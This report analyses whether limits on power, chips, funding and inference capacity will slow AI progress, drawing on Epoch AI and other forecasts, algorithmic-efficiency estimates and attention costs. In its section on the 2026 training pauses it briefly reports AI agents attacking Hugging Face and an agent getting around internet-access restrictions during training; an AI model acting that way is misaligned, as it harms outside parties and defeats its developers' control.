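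Training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and at that rate would reach the limit around May 2027, but they may have already stopped lengthening. *AI in 2030* cites reports that leading runs had settled at about two months, although Epoch AI's power projection included many that lasted more than 100 days. If runs stopped lengthening, a fivefold yearly increase in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

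### Epoch AI's four ceilings for 2030

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be in 2030 if physical supply were the only limit. For power, chips, data and latency, it projected the supply, estimated how much of it one developer could get, and converted the result into FLOP. It gave each assumption a range and repeatedly combined values drawn at random from those ranges, allowing for links between assumptions, since a world that invests heavily in chips will probably invest in power too.

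The power estimate starts with American data centres, which had about 40 GW of capacity. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to about 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary computing would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest developer got a third of this and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run could use about 8 GW.

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest possible run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
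| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. That is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, a step as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Growth at the historical rate of fourfold a year would produce almost exactly the same figure. Power would likely be the first limit, followed by chips. The estimate for data had the widest range, because nobody knows how well images and video can replace text.

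The study's conclusion is about what is physically possible, though people sometimes quote it as a forecast. It does not cover whether anyone would pay for such a run, whose chips and buildings would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### How the study's assumptions have held up

Epoch AI's assumptions about chips have held up well. It expected manufacturers to produce 30% to 100% more processors each year and new processors to be 44% faster each year, so computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. The actual growth was 2.5-fold, in the upper half of that range.

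The study's estimate of 30 GW for American AI data centres in 2030 already looks low, since AI data centres worldwide had reached tens of gigawatts by late 2025. But a training run of this size will probably also need more power than the 6 GW Epoch AI calculated. Epoch AI assumed that runs would become three times as long as the 72 days Meta took to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. If runs stay at about 100 days, the same run needs about 13 GW. *AI in 2030* projects about 10 GW by extending the trend in power use.

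Training compute was ahead of the study's projection in 2025. The projection started from runs of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 4 used ten times as much a year later. From there, growth of 3.3-fold a year would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030. As of 2026, no larger run is publicly known, but developers disclose so little that this is weak evidence of a slowdown.

The study also left out synthetic data, which reasoning models have since made much more important. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 turned tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems into trillions of tokens of training data.

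*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, still projects training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. It treats investment as the main uncertainty. The evidence since 2024 supports this, because no physical limit has turned out much tighter than Epoch AI expected, while the cost has grown greatly.

### Who pays

Cloud companies buy most of the hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026), the largest cloud companies' capital spending would reach nearly $700 billion that year, but even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand. Part of the money goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of older systems.

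According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), this capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, growing 50% to 60% a year. If it kept growing at 55% a year, $700 billion would become about $4 trillion in 2030.

AI companies' spending on compute is growing faster still. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI was spending roughly $13 billion a year in mid-2025, so threefold growth implies about $40 billion a year by mid-2026, close to Anthropic's current rate. Adding these sums to the cloud companies' capital spending would involve double counting, because much of the money is rent for the same chips.

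Revenue eventually has to cover spending. In December 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for the year was $4.5 billion of revenue and a loss of $5.2 billion, according to figures Epoch AI took from The Information, a technology news site. On those figures, investors were paying for more than half of the company's spending. *AI in 2030* notes that the leading developers' revenues had been growing two- to threefold a year, a pace that would bring them to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

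A leading chip design remains in use for the largest models for about four years. Recovering $700 billion of capital spending in that time would require about $175 billion of income a year, before the cost of electricity and staff. Companies invest again every year, so after four years of spending at the same level, the required income would be $700 billion a year. This rough calculation overstates the income needed, since buildings last longer than chips and older chips can still serve users. Also, $700 billion is only about 1% of the $60 trillion that the world pays for labour each year, so the investment could pay off if AI took over even a small part of that work.

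So far, companies have found the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's expansion and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though the leading developers' plans cost far more than their profits and perhaps more than they could raise themselves. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic uses Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's competing AI company.

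### Longer waits and more cautious investors

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that investors would slow AI progress long before the money ran out, because each tenfold increase in spending takes longer to show returns. The table gives its estimates of how long those returns take.

| Investment in compute | What takes the time | Time from plan to use |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
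| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

From the table's first row to its last, investment grows about 10,000-fold and the wait grows by four to five years, or roughly a year for each tenfold increase in investment. Epoch AI applied this pattern to OpenAI, which probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the longer waits would delay that to around 2035.

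The size of this delay depends heavily on how the waits add up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little under two tenfold increases, so a single extra wait of two years would move the date only to 2032. The 2035 estimate is based on delays accumulating along the way, which makes sense if investors wait for the results of each round before funding the next. If they commit to the next data centre while the current one is under construction, the waits overlap and much of the delay disappears.

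Epoch AI lists reasons the effect might be smaller. Better benchmarks could help investors judge a model's economic value before it goes on sale, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Builders can also work much faster than usual. The first phase of Colossus took 122 days, while a project of that size normally takes one to two years.

The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year, up from 2.2-fold in 2025. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The argument is about the stock of compute, which is not quite the same as spending, and projects that companies began in 2024 could hide a delay that affects later ones. But investors have clearly been willing to commit money sooner than Epoch AI expected. Chip factories take the longest to build, so the best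 test of the argument will come when the industry needs many new ones.

Investors would be most likely to stop investing if new models could do little that the old ones couldn't. *AI in 2030* describes how companies might then cut back on large training runs and earn money by serving existing models cheaply. Regulation, a recession or a war could also stop investment, even if the technology kept improving. War is a particular danger because chip production is concentrated in Taiwan, so it could cut off the supply of chips as well as the funding.

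### The estimate of a compute crunch

Demand for AI could also outgrow the supply of chips while investment is still rising. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce and compared that with the demand for tokens.

To estimate the supply, Epoch AI assumed that Kimi K2.6 was running on all 3.4 million Blackwell chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks at the end of 2025. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI calculated how long the chips would spend on arithmetic and on moving data. The two can mostly happen at the same time, so the slower one sets the speed. Epoch AI then adjusted the calculation to fit 111 real tests, in which chips reached about 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

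| Length of request (each with a 1,000-token answer) | World capacity, output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Longer requests reduce capacity because the chips have to process and reread more text. Epoch AI expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year if model size and request length stayed fixed.

Demand is harder to measure. Google recently reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the newsletter Exponential View estimates about 5 billion for all providers. Both figures have grown about tenfold a year. They include the tokens that models read, which greatly outnumber those they write. If models read eight tokens for every one they write, the 5 billion would include about 560 million tokens of output a second, and the chips could produce 36 times that amount. Even if demand grew tenfold a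 year and capacity 3.4-fold, closing that gap would take more than three years.

Agents that write software could cause a shortage much sooner. About 14 million software engineers use AI every day. If each used as much as the average employee at Meta, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second. At the level Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers, they would need about 4 billion, eight times what the Blackwell chips could supply for the longest requests. Most engineers probably use far less than that.

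The comparison has other weaknesses. Many of today's tokens come from models that are much smaller than Kimi K2.6 and need fewer chips. Some of the growth in demand came from lower prices and would slow if a shortage raised them. The supply estimate leaves out most of the world's AI compute, but it also assumes that none of the Blackwell chips are used for training or research. A growing shortage of compute for long agent tasks therefore seems likely, but not a general shortage that affects simple questions. Anthropic has already reduced its customers' quotas at busy times.

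The figures from November 2026 make supply look somewhat better. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold a year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity, because the newer measure also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. If demand still grows tenfold a year, it outgrows supply by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of the 2.9 implied in May. But Epoch AI has not published a matching update for demand.

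### Users and researchers compete for the same chips

Developers use the same chips to serve customers and to do research, so a shortage affects both. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to work other than inference and final training runs, mainly experiments. This work was therefore the largest source of compute that the company could redirect to serving more people.

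Suppose a developer uses 20% of its compute to serve customers and triples its total compute every year. Suppose also that demand for tokens grows tenfold a year, and that each unit of compute produces about 1.8 times as many tokens as the year before, in line with Epoch AI's November figures. Serving customers would then take 38% of the developer's compute after one year and 71% after two. In the third year, it would take more compute than the developer had.

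Developers can prevent this by raising prices or limiting use. They also have a good reason to keep training. *AI in 2030* assumes that using ten times as much training compute can cut the inference compute needed for the same quality by about nine tenths. A developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could then get the same results with 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101. Heavy demand from users also makes better models more valuable, and Epoch AI expects developers to keep expanding training and inference at similar rates. These incentives favor final training runs more than experiments, whose benefits are less certain and come later.

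Researchers are also becoming heavy users of inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. That rate would multiply it about 4,000-fold in a year, so it can't last long. These agents take up chips that could otherwise run experiments or serve customers.

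## How far a compute slowdown would slow capability

If compute grew more slowly, developers could still improve their models with better algorithms and data. How much this would help depends on how fast algorithms improve and whether that pace requires growing compute. Published estimates of the pace differ about twentyfold, and there is evidence that much of the improvement depends on compute.

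### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to estimate algorithmic efficiency. One is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and measure how fast the required compute falls. If one model reaches a score with 10²⁵ FLOP and another reaches it a year later with 10²⁴, efficiency has risen tenfold. The other is to fit a formula that relates performance to compute and release date across many models, and calculate the yearly gain from it.

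The best-known estimate is that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell threefold a year between 2012 and 2023 (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models into a single scale, the method behind the ECI. Its main estimate is a sixfold fall each year. The highest figures, 16- to 60-fold a year, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

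| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 (pretraining only) | 3-fold | 1.5- to 64-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2- to 50-fold |
| MIRI, forecast for the following year | 20-fold | 2- to 200-fold |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold |

The ranges overlap so much that these estimates hardly contradict each other. Epoch AI is confident only that efficiency rises "several times per year".

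### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. MIRI measured catch-up, meaning how much less compute later developers need to match an existing result. These developers know that the result is possible, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT with about 3% of the training compute. But distillation requires a larger model, and estimates usually leave out the compute used to train it. A high catch-up rate is therefore weak evidence that the leading developers could keep advancing without more compute.

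The data are also thin. MIRI calculated a separate rate for each of several performance levels, and most of these rates rest on a handful of models. The rates ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, with a weighted average of 57-fold and a median of 16-fold. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the high figures were due to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models that used unusually large amounts of compute. The commenter withdrew the claim because leaving them out lowered the average only to 44-fold and didn't change the median. The commenter still thought the figures were too high, partly because newer models do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, and partly because reasoning models save training compute by using more inference compute.

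Comparing a single pair of models can give an absurd estimate of how quickly training becomes more compute-efficient. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

Statistical formulas avoid such jumps but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill, an economist who has since worked on the compute-slowdown forecast, argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. None of the estimates fully captures gains from RL training, because few developers publish how much compute they use for it.

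### Gains that appear only at large scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, although both models are transformers and differ mostly in details. Better training data could explain part of this gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates another possibility, that some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

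The researchers started with a small modern transformer and replaced its newer components with older ones, such as earlier ways of marking the order of words. Most of these changes made less than a twofold difference to efficiency. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. The measured figure was 7.9 times, because the improvements partly overlap.

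They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they required a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the curves to a typical training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gave this breakdown:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7-fold from dividing compute between parameters and text as Chinchilla did
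- 2.6-fold from improvements that help equally at every size

These gains multiply to about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the total, in logarithmic terms, to the two changes that depend on scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

The measured yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on which design is used as the baseline. Suppose developers invent nothing new but train larger transformers each year. Each year's model saves more compute than the last when compared with an LSTM of the same size, so efficiency seems to rise by about 63% a year, even though it does not rise at all compared with an ordinary transformer. An estimate that uses an old design as its baseline can therefore count growth in compute as progress in algorithms.

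The breakdown depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest LSTM in the experiments had only 20.5 million parameters. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers. The study stops in 2023 and includes no RL training or experiments on data. Epoch AI points out that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than scale does.

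If Gundlach and colleagues are right about the main pattern, a compute slowdown would also delay the discovery of new methods, because a method that saves a lot of compute only in large runs looks unremarkable in a small trial. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that worked in small trials and failed in large ones. Developers therefore need large experiments to find out which methods are worth using.

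### GPT-5, a better model from a smaller run

GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4.5 even though it probably took less training compute. If GPT-5 took a fifth as much as Grok 4, it took about 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with possibly 3 × 10²⁶ for models of GPT-4.5's generation. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Leading models normally take about a year to gain that much, but OpenAI released these two six months apart. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting scores into time horizons implies that GPT-5 can do tasks nearly eight times as long as GPT-4.5 can.

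So a company can make a much better model without a larger training run, though perhaps not without more compute overall. The total for GPT-5 leaves out the experiments that led to it, and GPT-5 uses more compute per answer because it reasons at length. The total may also leave out the compute for larger models that helped produce the training data. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on outputs from GPT-4.5.

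The gain may also be hard to repeat. Epoch AI estimated that the switch to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but a developer can make that switch only once.

### From compute growth to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast estimates how much a slowdown would matter. Their derivation has four steps:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by s%, then

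   horizon growth = s × (growth in training compute + growth in efficiency).

2. The yearly improvement in algorithms depends on experimental compute, E, and on how good the algorithms already are, A. It is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly.

3. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If efficiency grows too fast, A^β outpaces E^λ and the growth rate falls. If it grows too slowly, the rate rises. It therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, and while compute is growing quickly, half of any gap closes within months.

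4. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate g, then

   horizon growth = s × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth if s stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that s has stayed constant, because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

These growth rates are measured on a log scale, so halving the rate of something that grows fourfold a year leaves it growing twofold a year. At half the growth rate, compute and time horizons both take twice as long to double.

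Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at 0.454, and they cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, ten times the training compute and the same algorithms would make the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. If experimental compute also grew tenfold, algorithms would eventually improve enough to make it about 7.7 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, almost half of that gain comes from better algorithms. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage every year.

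### The test on two model families

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first step on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, within which the method is the same. They plotted the models' time horizons, most of them estimated from benchmark scores, against training compute on logarithmic axes. If s is constant, each family's points should form a straight line, and the lines should have the same slope.

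Whitfill and colleagues fitted one common slope to 30 data points and got an R² of 0.906, so compute explained about 91% of the variation in time horizons that remained after they allowed for differences in starting level between families and benchmarks. The lines flattened somewhat at the top. One reason may be that Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had too little for their size. When Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to correct for this, the R² rose to 0.949.

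This is good evidence that time horizons rise predictably with compute when methods stay the same, at least for these two families. The algorithms within each family did not change, so it is no evidence for the second part of the model, that progress in algorithms depends on experimental compute. That part matters most for whether better algorithms could replace missing compute.

Returns to compute may also diminish, since a curve that lets s fall as compute grows fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Under that curve, the slowdown would delay AI's ability to do tasks that take a person a week by seven years instead of two.

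### The projection to 2033

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection on OpenAI's forecast of its spending on compute, which The Information had reported. In this forecast, compute grows at nearly its historical rate until about 2028, then grows more slowly. They assumed that the growth rate for 2029 to 2030 would continue afterwards, and that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep growing at the same pace as before.

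With a compute slowdown, models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. They would reach 80% seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

These dates are already inconsistent with more recent results, because the projection starts from the seven-month doubling time in METR's original data. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Anthropic estimated about four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR also estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026.

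METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, so going from 16 hours to a month takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings. That is about 14 months at four months per doubling, or about 27 months if the growth rate of compute halves. The table shows the same calculation for the slower growth in training compute that limited power could cause, starting from the recent rate of about 4.5-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
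|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold (recent rate) | 4 months | 14 months |
| 2.3-fold (power for the largest run grows 50% a year) | 7.2 months | 24 months |
| 2.1-fold (half the recent growth rate) | 8 months | 27 months |
| 1.9-fold (power for the largest run grows 25% a year) | 9.4 months | 32 months |

If the recent rate continued from March 2026, AI would be able to do month-long tasks by about May 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast begins. Even if compute growth had halved that month, AI would be able to do them by mid-2028, earlier than Whitfill and colleagues expected without any slowdown. The proportional rule may still be right, but a slowdown after 2028 would mainly delay AI's ability to do tasks much longer than a month.

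The four-month rate is hard to check. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The starting point is also a minimum, so the wait could be shorter than the table shows.

### Why progress sped up

The faster trend casts doubt on the model as well as the dates it projects. If time horizons now double every four months instead of every seven, they are growing 1.75 times as fast as before. The model fits this only if compute growth has also sped up by the same factor, but growth in training compute has not sped up that much.

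The growth of RL training probably explains part of the difference. RL's share of training compute rose quickly from almost nothing, but developers cannot keep increasing it for long. If that rise was the main cause, time horizons may return to a slower trend even while total compute keeps growing. Better data could be a more lasting cause, because developers can keep building new tasks for models to practise on.

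The main model leaves out another input, human researchers. Whitfill and colleagues added OpenAI's staff, which had grown 1.6-fold a year, and found that halving the growth rate of compute slowed horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Others have estimated that staff at leading developers grows two- to threefold a year, which would put the slowdown closer to 40%. Extra staff would make up for only a small part of the loss, and a company that can't afford more chips may not be hiring quickly either.

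### Whether AI research can replace missing compute

AI systems can do research, and their number and ability can grow much faster than a company's staff. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models do more research, which produces better algorithms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to accelerate without any growth in compute or staff.

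The strength of the feedback is the product of three numbers:

- how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort, which they put at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year
- how much the ECI rises when efficiency grows, which they put at 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase, or about 4.5 points per doubling
- how much research effort rises for each additional ECI point, which nobody has measured properly

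If the product is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. For the product to reach 1, a model that scores one ECI point higher would have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling would be only about 4% per point.

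The threshold depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency rises sixfold a year while research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 9%, which matches the estimated actual gain. If efficiency rises tenfold, it falls to about 7%, and AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. With the METR survey's lower figures, the feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration in all three cases. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

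Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. If the feedback has strength L, and compute and staff both grow at rate g, the equations of Cunningham and colleagues imply that capability grows in proportion to g / (1 − L). A gain of 9% per point makes L about 0.56, so progress is 2.3 times as fast as it would be without feedback.

But progress is still proportional to g, so halving the growth of compute and staff halves progress unless the feedback also gets stronger. To make up for the loss, L would have to rise from 0.56 to 0.78, a gain of about 12% per ECI point. That seems possible, since Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. However, a shortage of compute could also weaken the feedback, because AI systems that do research need chips to run and more chips to test their ideas.

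Epoch AI raises a more basic objection to models of this kind, which treat better algorithms as the product of research. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured algorithmic gain came from training the same designs at a larger scale, which automated researchers could not do on a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they are too advanced for the available training compute.

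AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two steps of training use equal compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if that step needed no compute at all, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that end when the remaining steps hold back progress. They also think it plausible that AI will speed up work whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code, before it speeds up progress in broader abilities.

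Automated researchers might still overcome these limits by discovering a design that performs far better with the same compute. Epoch AI can't rule this out but thinks such designs are probably hard to find, since people have been looking for them for years.

The recent speed of progress doesn't reliably show how strong the feedback is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a similar threshold and shows that AI progress could pass it before any acceleration was visible. Progress can also be rapid without feedback, such as when companies spend more. Better evidence would come from trials that measure how much more research a team completes when it switches to a better model.

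### What forecasters expect

The forecasts differ mainly in whether they treat algorithms as a separate source of progress. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute as the year before, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve threefold. They multiply these to get about 11-fold annual growth in effective compute, which they round down to tenfold.

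If spending stopped growing, compute would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold. If algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, and its growth rate would fall by 38%. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic research depends on compute, so algorithmic progress would slow too, and overall progress would slow by 69%. The evidence favours at least some dependence, so 38% is probably too low, but it does not support a precise figure.

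Ho and colleagues extend past progress to project that AI will handle tasks of about 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They warn that this method ignores the causes of the trend and would miss a slowdown in any of them. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI also extends recent trends. It considers changes in investor sentiment, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy the most likely causes of a slowdown, while automated research could make progress faster than it predicts. It agrees with Whitfill and colleagues that algorithmic progress is closely tied to compute.

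Ord expects progress to slow only a little in 2026 and appreciably from 2027, partly because RL will no longer be cheap to scale up. Ord also expects time horizons to keep rising for a while as developers spend more on each attempt, because METR's measure does not account for that cost. Continued growth in time horizons during 2026 would therefore be weak evidence against this forecast. Costs per task and results on work that is hard to grade would be a better test.

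Other forecasters give more weight to acceleration. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Anthropic would benefit if investors believed this, and such a system might still need a lot of compute.

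### The training pauses of 2026

Developers did interrupt training in 2026, but for safety reasons. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its RL training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier RL training tasks for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

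In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Neither company blamed a shortage of power or chips for any of these pauses. During a pause in training, a developer can use the chips to serve customers or run experiments it considers safe, so its total compute may keep growing even if its next model is delayed. Anyone who uses release dates from 2026 and 2027 to test whether compute is slowing AI progress will have to allow for these delays.

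## What a longer context costs

Patel objects that the compute needed for attention rises with the square of the context's length. This is true of the original transformer, but many newer models use designs that avoid much of the extra computation, usually at some risk of losing information.

### How attention works

In each layer, the model works out in four steps which earlier tokens matter for the current one:

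1. The model turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what kind of information would help with this token, the key describes what kind of information the token offers, and the value contains that information.
2. The model multiplies the current token's query by the key of every earlier token, which gives each earlier token a score.
3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
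4. It multiplies each earlier token's value by its weight, adds up the results and passes the total to the rest of the layer.

When a model processes "she" in "Maria lent Tom the book because she had finished it", it should give "Maria" a high weight. Each layer compares words many times in parallel, in units called heads, so that different heads can capture different relationships.

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the 10,000th token requires 9,999 comparisons. Reading a prompt of n tokens therefore takes about n²/2 comparisons, and a prompt twice as long takes four times as many. The rest of the model does the same amount of work for every token, however long the prompt is.

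### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Chips handle a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, they process the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so they can process its tokens in parallel, and their calculation speed limits how quickly they finish. They save each token's keys and values in the KV cache.

Models then write the answer one token at a time, which engineers call decoding. The cache saves them from recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, but they have to fetch all of it from memory for every new token. As *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they do so little arithmetic with each number they fetch that memory speed limits decoding.

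One read of the model's parameters can serve hundreds of users, but most of the KV cache must be read separately for each user, because each user's history is different. Long contexts therefore use up both the space and the bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce. This is partly why Epoch AI's estimate of the world's serving capacity falls from 20 billion to 500 million tokens a second as requests get longer.

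### The cost for Llama 3 70B

Llama 3 70B is an older open model whose simple design makes its compute easy to calculate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) lists 80 layers with 64 heads each, and each head works with lists of 128 numbers. Comparing a token with an earlier one and adding in the earlier token's value takes 2 × (128 + 128) FLOP per head, or about 2.6 million FLOP across all heads and layers. Applying the parameters takes about another 140 billion FLOP per token.

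Each group of eight heads shares one set of keys and values to save memory. The cache therefore holds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 numbers per token, or about 328 kilobytes at two bytes each.

| | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention work to read the prompt | 0.08 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 21.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 256-fold |
| Other work to read the prompt | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 17.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 16-fold |
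| Total work | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 39.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 33-fold |
| KV cache | 2.6 GB | 41.9 GB | 16-fold |

Attention accounts for 7% of the computation needed to process the shorter prompt and 55% for the longer one. For this model, the quadratic growth in attention starts to matter at tens of thousands of tokens.

The cache grows only in proportion to the context, but it becomes a problem sooner. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) also gives 41.9 GB as the size of the cache for a single long request. A server with eight 80 GB chips has about 500 GB left after loading the model's parameters, enough for 11 long requests or 190 short ones. With fewer requests sharing each read of the parameters, the server has to fetch about 55 GB from memory for each token it writes for the long requests, compared with 3.4 GB for the short ones.

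### Designs that cut the cost

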